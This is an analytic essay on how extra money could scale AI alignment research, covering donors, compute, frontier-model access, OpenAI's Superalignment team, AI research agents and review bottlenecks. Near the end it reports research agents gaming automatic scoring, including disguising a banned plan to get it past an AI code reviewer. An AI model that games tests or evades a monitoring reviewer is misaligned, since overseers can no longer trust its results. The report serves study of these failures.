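If grantmakers already have more money than they can place, a small donor who gives to technical research may add little. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a forum essay from before Anthropic's listing, urges donors to fund political advocacy instead. It points out that research and training groups such as FAR.AI and MATS received tens of millions of dollars, while the largest safety group that can lobby freely spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. The AI industry spent more than $100 million. Its main argument is that companies can ignore safety research that slows them down unless a law makes them use it.

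American tax law accounts for some of this gap. Charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts may do only limited lobbying, and most large foundations cannot or will not support groups that do more. Individual donors can support those groups, but they cannot deduct the gifts. In the essay's example, giving $1 million to a research charity costs a donor with an income of $5 million about $659,000 after tax relief, the same as giving $659,000 to a lobbying group.

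Readers replied that some advocacy charities are also short of money, so a group's tax status matters less than whether it does research or advocacy. One pointed out that the essay had missed several of Coefficient Giving's policy grants. Another noted that outsiders find it hard to tell which lobbyists do good work.

Some donors prefer advocacy to research for a reason largely unrelated to how well funded research is. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) argues that alignment research may well fail to solve the problem before superintelligent AI arrives, and favours campaigning for governments to slow AI down. The same donor's *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) aims for a global ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe.

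Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. If that is still true, more people who can design good projects would help more than additional money or grantmakers.

Small projects seem to be in a different position. Grantmaking.ai, a new scheme housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for a $1 million pool in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33 of them. The Long-Term Future Fund, an older source of small grants for AI safety, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and has since closed.

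Part of the disagreement comes from funders' different standards. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. A donor with a lower standard sees those rejected projects as evidence that research lacks money.

Research could also run short of money quickly if AI companies lost most of their value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely an 80% fall was within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and donors from the AI companies have much of their wealth in AI. If prices fell soon after funders had concentrated on one agenda, people just trained for it might lose their jobs, and few funders would have money to revive its rivals.

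## Compute and access to frontier models

A newly funded team can buy compute quickly, but what it learns from that compute depends on the problems it studies and on whether the companies that own the best models let it examine the models' internals.

### What the research uses compute for

Alignment researchers use compute to train models, to run them and record what they do, and to fine-tune them, which means training a finished model a little further. A theorist at ARC trying to prove something about neural networks needs little more than a small network to check a conjecture against. Interpretability researchers run a model many thousands of times while recording its internal activity. AI control researchers repeatedly give a capable model long tasks, with and without safeguards. The most expensive experiments involve training a large model several times under different conditions, for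 instance to find out which part of its training gave it a hidden goal.

The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund for outside researchers, covers most of this range. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the first grants. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems, which probably needs little compute. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a new training method at a meaningful scale to see whether it makes models more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a whole AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

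Organisations rarely publish what they spend on compute per researcher, so the size of grants is the best available guide. The Alignment Project's grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, which also have to cover salaries. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced up to £5 million of additional cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. The full £5 million would come to about £83,000 per project if shared equally among the 60 projects.

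Suppose that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models, rents for $2.50 an hour, though real prices vary with the chip and the contract. One GPU running all year would then cost about $22,000, and £83,000 would pay for four or five of them. The extra $180 million in the opening example would rent about 8,200 GPUs for a year, or 164 for each of the agenda's fifty people. By comparison, Harvard Gazette's *Massive increase of computing power for Kempner Institute* describes an expanded university cluster with a total of 1,144 GPUs, which its director thinks very few academic institutions match.

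### How money becomes compute

The quickest way to get compute is to rent it by the hour from a cloud provider. A researcher can start the same day if the provider has the right chips available, so this suits small or irregular experiments. A group that needs hundreds of GPUs at once usually has to reserve them for months or years. Reserving lowers the hourly price and guarantees access, but the group may wait weeks or months for a large block, and it has to commit the money before it knows which experiments will be worth running.

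Building a cluster is the slowest way to get compute. iAfrica's *University of Cape Town to Build Africa's Largest AI-Dedicated GPU Compute Cluster* reports that the university expects the cluster to be running within 12 months. The university has unusual advantages, because it is using its own upgraded data centre and software from a research cloud that has served scientists since 2015. An alignment non-profit without a data centre or engineers to run one would probably need more than a year, which is a large part of the time available to a funder who expects transformative AI within three years.

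Chip shortages tend to hurt small buyers more than large ones. The biggest AI developers and cloud companies order chips long before delivery, and providers have good reason to favour customers who sign long contracts. A group that wants 500 GPUs for six weeks has to take what is left, which may be only older chips or chips spread over several sites. Those are acceptable for many small experiments but not for training one large model.

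Electricity supply limits anyone who wants to own a large cluster. If each GPU draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 8,200 of them would need more than 11 megawatts. Few universities or non-profits have that much spare capacity, and a new grid connection can take years. An agenda growing that fast would almost certainly have to rent GPUs.

### Free compute for outside researchers

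Groups that cannot afford to rent or build compute can apply for donated compute. The Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million, offers each successful applicant a package that can combine cash, credits for cloud computing or commercial models, and advice from the institute's researchers. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60. New partners raised the total funding to £27 million.

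OpenAI, one of those partners, gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. It explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the money would let the programme fund more proposals that reviewers had already vetted. In that round, at least, good projects were held up by a lack of money, not a lack of grantmaker attention. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it planned to open another round in the summer, but it later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

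Companies also give compute away directly. Thinking Machines Lab offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The grants cover research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the suggested topics require altering a model, such as finding out when narrow fine-tuning causes broad changes in behaviour, or whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away.

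The largest offer came in October 2026, when Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million worth of compute over five years (CNA, *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*). At the assumed rental price, $50 million a year would rent about 2,300 GPUs running continuously. According to Nvidia, most of the compute will go to the wider British AI safety and security community, and the rest will support three university groups. On the day of the announcement, wallstreet-online's *250 Millionen US-Dollar* reported that the company had not yet chosen the cloud providers or settled the technical and commercial terms.

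| Source of compute | Amount | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Up to £5 million in Amazon credits across all projects, plus credits for using commercial models | Closed to new applications |
| Tinker grants, Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant | Open-weight models only |
| Nvidia's pledge | $50 million a year for five years | British research on the safety and security of AI agents |
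| Center for AI Safety cluster | Shared use of 80 GPUs | Research on machine-learning safety |

The last of these is a standing service for researchers outside industry. Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* justifies it on the grounds that large models are difficult as well as expensive to run. With a shared cluster, each small group doesn't have to hire its own engineers. Smaller schemes include Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which offers grants, office space and compute to people who want to work at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

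These schemes are useful to an agenda that wants to grow tenfold, but they are small or narrowly targeted. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value and may win it future customers, so companies will tend to support work that uses their own products. Credits also can't cover salaries, so a theory agenda can't use them to pay its mathematicians.

### Access to the models themselves

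Buying compute does not give a researcher the right to examine a frontier model. Most frontier developers keep their best models' parameters private and sell access only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive replies.

| What the researcher has | What it allows | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Measuring how a model behaves, and fine-tuning where the developer offers it | Payment or credits |
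| Open-weight model | Reading and changing internal activity, and retraining | Free download, plus compute |
| Parameters of a private frontier model | The same work on the most capable models | A job at the developer or an agreement with it |
| Developer's training process | Changing the data or rewards and seeing how a behaviour develops | A job at the developer or an unusually close agreement |

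OpenAI acknowledged the gap when it made its grant to the Alignment Project. It wrote that work requiring frontier models and a great deal of compute is often difficult for independent researchers, while companies like itself are in "a unique position" to pursue it. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its own research as hard to replace, but it also argued that outsiders often do as well or better on conceptual and exploratory questions. The mathematics and economics projects in the first round fit that division of labour.

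A larger grant would not remove developers' reasons for refusing access. Leaked parameters could let a rival or a hostile government copy the model, and training details are trade secrets. Governments have more bargaining power than charities. The UK AI Security Institute's staff have priority access to leading models, while the compute it offers grantees consists of cloud and API credits.

Researchers outside the frontier developers can still do a lot with open-weight models or with small models that they train to have a particular flaw, but the results may not hold for more capable systems. If the evidence came to favour an agenda that depends on changing how frontier models are trained, much of the growth would have to happen inside the developers. Outside funders could train people for those jobs, as fellowships already do, but they could not decide how many people the companies hired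 or how much compute those people received.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Researchers at an AI developer have access to its models, but they compete with its other teams for compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented example. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set out a four-year plan to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

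Compute was central to the plan because the team intended to automate its own work. It would first build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to run and improve it. The earlier stages also needed compute, because the team had to find a training method that worked on tasks people cannot easily judge, search the resulting model for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI also tried to bring in people quickly from a neighbouring field by recruiting machine-learning experts with no background in alignment.

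Less than a year later the team no longer existed. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra GPUs between budgets. The sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike had written publicly after resigning that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

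The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a small share at first and most of it at the end. The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year after that, the promised amount would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a lack of compute stopped it from trying more ambitious ideas. Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the company soon reinstated. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. Another source thought the team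 had been short of compute from the beginning.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company would put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of broader research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who sit beside the people training new models may find it easier to work on those models, but they no longer have their own budget. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

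Researchers can therefore plan little around a vague pledge from a company's leaders. A firmer pledge would specify the number of GPU hours per quarter and name someone outside the team who can enforce it. Coefficient Giving could at least write its conditions for Resolution's compute money into a grant agreement, whereas the Superalignment team depended on its own employer for compute.

### How far compute can replace researchers

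If compute is easier to obtain than supervisors, a funder may want to buy more of it and hire fewer people. Whether that works depends on how well one replaces the other. Economists often describe this with a formula in which *Y* is research effort, *L* is researchers' labour and *C* is compute:

Y = (α·L^ρ + (1−α)·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of labour relative to compute. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. If σ is 2, a cost-minimising employer uses about 2% more compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

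If σ is above 1, compute and people are substitutes, and the ten supervisors in the opening example could get much more done by running many more experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements. Extra compute then helps less and less, and effort can't rise past a fixed limit unless the agenda also adds people. If σ is zero, each researcher needs a set amount of compute, and anything beyond that sits idle. The table uses an α of 0.5 and shows how *Y* changes when an agenda gets ten times the compute and no new people.

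| σ | ρ | Research effort with ten times the compute | Limit with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 times | None |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 times | None |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 times | About 4 times |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | −∞ | No change | No change |

The two inputs are interchangeable when α is 0.5, so ten times the researchers with no extra compute would also raise effort 1.8 times if σ is 0.5. Increasing both inputs tenfold raises effort tenfold, whatever the value of σ. The duplication effect then reduces the gain, because *Y* replaces the number of researchers in Jones's equation.

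Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their first version gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

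Whitfill and Wu's second version counted experiments instead of raw compute. An experiment on a model close to the frontier needs more compute as the best models grow, so they divided each company's research compute by the amount it used for training. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

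The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it. A frontier experiment then costs ten times as much as before. If wages have doubled, researchers have become more expensive relative to compute but cheaper relative to experiments. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. This looks like a switch to the cheaper input in the first version, but in the second it looks like paying more for something that researchers could not replace.

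The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version also includes training compute, so under this assumption its estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong. The first version has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and it did. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just below 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

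Other researchers mostly assume a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* sets it to 1 in its main model and says that if scientists are harder to replace than this implies, the best plan may put more money into people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a baseline of 0.61 and allows values from 0 to 0.83. It notes that similar models use 0.5 to 0.67, based on substitution between capital and labour in the whole economy.

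All of this concerns research that makes AI more capable. For alignment, σ probably depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. Whitfill and Wu point out that if a company can learn reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest training run, it can run a thousand times as many as it could at full size with the same compute. An alignment agenda whose findings carry over from small models could make good use of more researchers without much more compute. An agenda that needs frontier models would have to expand both together, and a funder who bought only one would waste much of the money.

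Whitfill and Wu hope to measure σ with randomised trials. A funder could run a rough version before concentrating its funding on an agenda. It would double the compute of half the agenda's teams, chosen at random, and a year later ask reviewers to compare the work without knowing which teams had the extra compute. Compute and labour are also becoming harder to separate, because some of the compute a group buys now runs AI agents that do part of the researchers' work.

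## AI research agents as extra labour

Most of the limits described so far arise because people take years to learn the work and use up their colleagues' time while learning it. An AI research agent is an AI system that does research tasks such as coding, running experiments and writing up results. A group can start hundreds of agents in a day, without first supervising each one for three years. If agents can do most of the work, an agenda could absorb a lot of money while hiring very few people.

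In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that a shortage of researchers holds alignment back because the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They built agents to do some of the work, at a cost of $22 per agent-hour, including model training, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. At that price, the extra $180 million in the opening example would keep about 930 agents running day and night for a year. The agenda could spend its whole budget almost at once, but that alone would not make the agents' work useful.

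### What agents do and what people do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the work, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. OpenAI's researchers used agents more in every phase between January and August 2026, especially for code, technical help and monitoring experiments. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

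Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe a nearly complete research loop. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 one known flaw at a time to remove from a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Each agent repeats the same steps:

1. It reads a survey of earlier methods, which other agents have compiled, and a leaderboard of the results so far.
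2. It chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper before any results exist.
3. It submits its code to another AI system, which rejects the code if it breaks the rules or does not match the paper.
4. It trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. It sends the trained model to a separate program for scoring and posts the result to a forum that the other agents read.

Chen and colleagues chose the ten flaws, selected and checked the tests for each one, and wrote the rules. Five agents then worked in parallel on each flaw for up to 48 hours.

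### Problems with a score

Agents have done best where a computer can score each attempt. Wen and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. Two Anthropic researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production.

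Chen and colleagues guarded against narrow results of this kind by using three to five public tests for each flaw. They measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

For example, a model that starts at 60% and reaches 80% has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across the tests. That mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any one test, so a successful method had to improve it on all of them. Chen and colleagues also threw out methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

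For all ten flaws, the best method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the flaws. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use.

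This comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which probably did well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest and note that researchers at frontier developers might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. They also did not test whether the gains would persist through long further training on other tasks.

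In an early test closer to real use, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The test covered only the same ten flaws, and the unfinished version had already received some alignment training.

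Agents also do well on scored problems outside alignment. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents tried to improve on published methods for 20 scientific benchmarks, and each beat those methods on average. The best agent's average gain was 10.4%, though a few very large improvements account for much of it.

Many agents working on one problem may repeat each other's work. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy relied on the same basic technique, and 95% of those for power seeking shared a different one. Because the agents share a model and read the same literature, duplication could be strong, and the thousandth agent on a problem may add very little. Sharing results seems to help. In a single run without the forum where agents share results, the share of the gap closed for sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%.

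### Open-ended questions

Agents have done much worse on questions without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built on. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and GPUs for experiments.

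The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

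Both agents gave up on promising ideas too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours because of small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

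Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI systems had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. However, a rerun of one project with different software and a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the failures. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, as did Chen and colleagues, so the difference in their results probably comes more from the kind of problem than from the model.

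*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (October 2026) reported a similar gap across twelve models and 64 tasks. When the instructions spelled out every requirement, the average success rate was 89.1% on software tasks and 49.0% on research tasks. When the instructions left some requirements out, the strongest models kept 56 to 81% of their score on software but only 30 to 66% on research. A program that breaks an unstated requirement usually fails in a way the agent can see. An experiment that lacks a proper control still runs and gives a result, so the agent sees no error.

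OpenAI's own agents also need frequent help. The company announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure is rough because OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

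OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. By mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for each workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, fifty people would spend about $7.5 million at the median rate and $87.5 million at the higher one. An agenda can therefore spend a lot on agents without hiring, but OpenAI does not claim that its research speeds up in proportion to its use of agents.

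### The speed-up formula

Suppose agents do a share *a* of a project's work *s* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The speed-up of the whole project is:

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

By Amdahl's law, the work that agents can't speed up limits how much faster a project can finish. If agents do 80% of the work 20 times faster, a 100-day project still needs 20 days of human work plus four days of agent work, so it finishes about 4.2 times faster. Even if the agents worked instantly, the human work would limit the project to finishing five times faster.

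| Share of the work that agents speed up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.8 times | 4.2 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 4.2 times | 10.3 times | 20 times |

Extending agents to more of the work can matter as much as making them faster. Agents that do 95% of the work five times faster help as much as agents that do 80% of it 20 times faster. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main limits on progress.

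A speed-up of 4.2 would still be very valuable, since ten supervisors needed about six years to become 42 in the earlier model of training. But the duplication effect applies to agents' work too, so if λ is 0.5, the agenda's output would only about double.

The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking agents' work. If checking takes ten days, the 100-day project takes 34 days with agents, and the speed-up falls from 4.2 to 2.9. The formula can understate the gain as well, because cheap agents make it worth running experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run.

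### The review limit

Software companies have already seen checking become a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before accepting.

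The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Part of this increase would probably have happened anyway, and the main estimate for the effect of AI tools is a factor of 1.46. Developers' output rose only about 12% when they first adopted the tools, then seemed to keep growing as they used them more. Agents may not need years of training, but the people who direct them still take months to learn to use them well. The company gave its staff unlimited access to the tools, so its gains are more likely to be an upper bound than an average.

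The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools took over much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, but that measure misses unnoticed bugs and hard-to-maintain code.

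Weak review is more dangerous in alignment than in ordinary software. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, so reviewers cannot reliably catch errors. One such task is judging how much a test on today's models reveals about a much more capable model.

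Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors on such tasks to be harder to find than human ones, even if the agents are not trying to mislead anyone. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose five studies each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. All five would be wrong once in 100,000 cases if their errors were independent, but one time in ten if a shared mistaken assumption caused all the errors. A reviewer who wrongly treated the studies as independent would be far too confident. In most sciences later work eventually exposes such mistakes, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

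AI reviewers can take on some of the checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points raised only by AI reviewers, 81.8% were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers matched only 46.3% of the human reviewers' specific criticisms, and the AI reviewers repeated one another far more often than the human reviewers did. AI reviewers are therefore more useful alongside human reviewers than as replacements for them.

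It is also unclear whether AI reviewers can recognise good research. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either paper, but both were poor, so this does not show whether it would have accepted a good one. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three cases from the organisation Arcadia Impact and argues that researchers need better tools for inspecting what agents did and deciding whether the results are useful.

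### Senior judgement and junior jobs

People in the field disagree about how far automation can go and whose work it will replace. Resolution expects theory to make more of the work automatable. Its founders think a proof, or even a rough argument towards one, rules out bad directions better than many experiments do, so researchers could safely let agents explore more on their own. Agents have also become much better at mathematics. But the founders think people must still choose which theorems are worth proving, because current models do not match the judgement of the best human researchers. The founders are not confident that automation will work in time.

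The hiring managers MATS interviewed put more weight on that judgement and expect automation to make it more valuable. That expectation implies fewer jobs for juniors who mainly run experiments, and Resolution's preference for experienced recruits is consistent with this.

The evidence so far suggests that the value of senior judgement depends on the problem. Chen and colleagues started 30 groups of agents from ideas written by experienced researchers and let another 30 choose their own direction, and both sets did about equally well. The experienced researchers' guidance added little once the flaws and tests were in place, but choosing the flaws and tests had already taken judgement. On the open-ended questions, the agents lacked judgement. He and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of AI tools between junior and senior engineers, but they counted pull requests, which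 measure how much engineers produce rather than how well they choose their work.

Agents might also let each supervisor take on more trainees by answering their routine questions. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help colleagues fix faulty experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. But trainees who hand their routine experiments to agents may never learn to notice when a result looks wrong.

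An agenda that stops hiring juniors saves supervisors' time now but has fewer supervisors later. In the earlier model, trainees take three years to become supervisors, so an agenda with ten supervisors would still have 21 after three years even if it took on no new trainees. After ten years, it would have about 15 instead of about 110. A funder who expects transformative AI within three years would lose little by favouring agents over trainees. A funder with a longer horizon would be betting that agents will learn to supervise research by the time the agenda runs short of human supervisors.

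### Agendas with results that are cheap to check

How much agent labour an agenda can use depends mostly on how much of the checking a computer can do.

| Kind of work | What a computer can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Removing known flaws from models | Scores on a set of tests | Whether the tests reflect real use |
| AI control | Whether safeguards stop simulated attacks | Whether a real system would attack in the same way |
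| Interpretability | Whether a tool finds a flaw that researchers planted | Whether it would find a flaw that nobody planted |
| Scalable oversight | Whether a method works on questions with known answers | Whether it works where nobody knows the answer |
| Mathematical theory | Whether a formal proof is valid | Whether the theorem matters for real systems |

If a supervisor needs two days to judge an agent's paper, and the ten supervisors in the opening example spend half their working time on this, they can judge about 625 papers a year. At the $3,000 per paper that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for model time, those papers would cost less than $2 million a year, plus the cost of GPUs. If AI reviewers could reliably pick out the best tenth, the supervisors could keep up with ten times as many papers, but the model time would still cost less than $20 million. Most of the extra $180 million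 would remain unspent.

Automatic scoring removes most of that limit, because the same tests can grade 150 methods or 15,000 without anyone reading them all. If the evidence came to favour work of this kind, the agenda could probably use far more money within months, and hiring speed would matter less to a funder. Theory is harder to classify, because a computer can check a proof but a supervisor has to decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

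Agents can also game automatic scoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that copied a test's format or disguised a banned plan to get it past the AI system that reviewed their code. None of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as their best, but they warn that an agent trying harder to evade detection could do more damage.

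Somebody also has to keep writing good tests. Agents that worked on a single test produced methods that did not work on other tests, and a rare or unknown flaw has no test. Some flaws may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Each attempt would take much longer than the 30 minutes of training in Chen and colleagues' study, and the agenda would again be short of compute.

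## The Manhattan Project

The United States tested the first atomic bomb less than three years after it put its army in charge of building one. The Manhattan Project was a crash programme, meaning it had exceptional money, authority and priority to reach a set goal as fast as possible. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found in an Army personnel report that the project had 125,310 contractor employees in June 1944, 22 months after the Army set it up. Most of them built or ran factories. The laboratory that designed the bombs had a couple of thousand staff at most.

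### From a committee to a construction programme

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a uranium nucleus can break into two roughly equal pieces when a neutron hits it. This process, fission, releases a great deal of energy and a few more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can keep the reaction going.

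By May 1941 physicists knew of two materials that might make a bomb, uranium-235 and plutonium, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a US Department of Energy history. Only one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235, and it is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it would mean using its slightly lower weight. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor, and nobody had yet built a reactor.

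The government began slowly. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939, and its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. AIP's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists the committee's several reorganisations before the Army took over. Meanwhile, university laboratories did most of the research, largely with money from private foundations.

In July 1941 a British committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. An American review in November could only place the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms. It estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, but the separation plants eventually cost about $1 billion.

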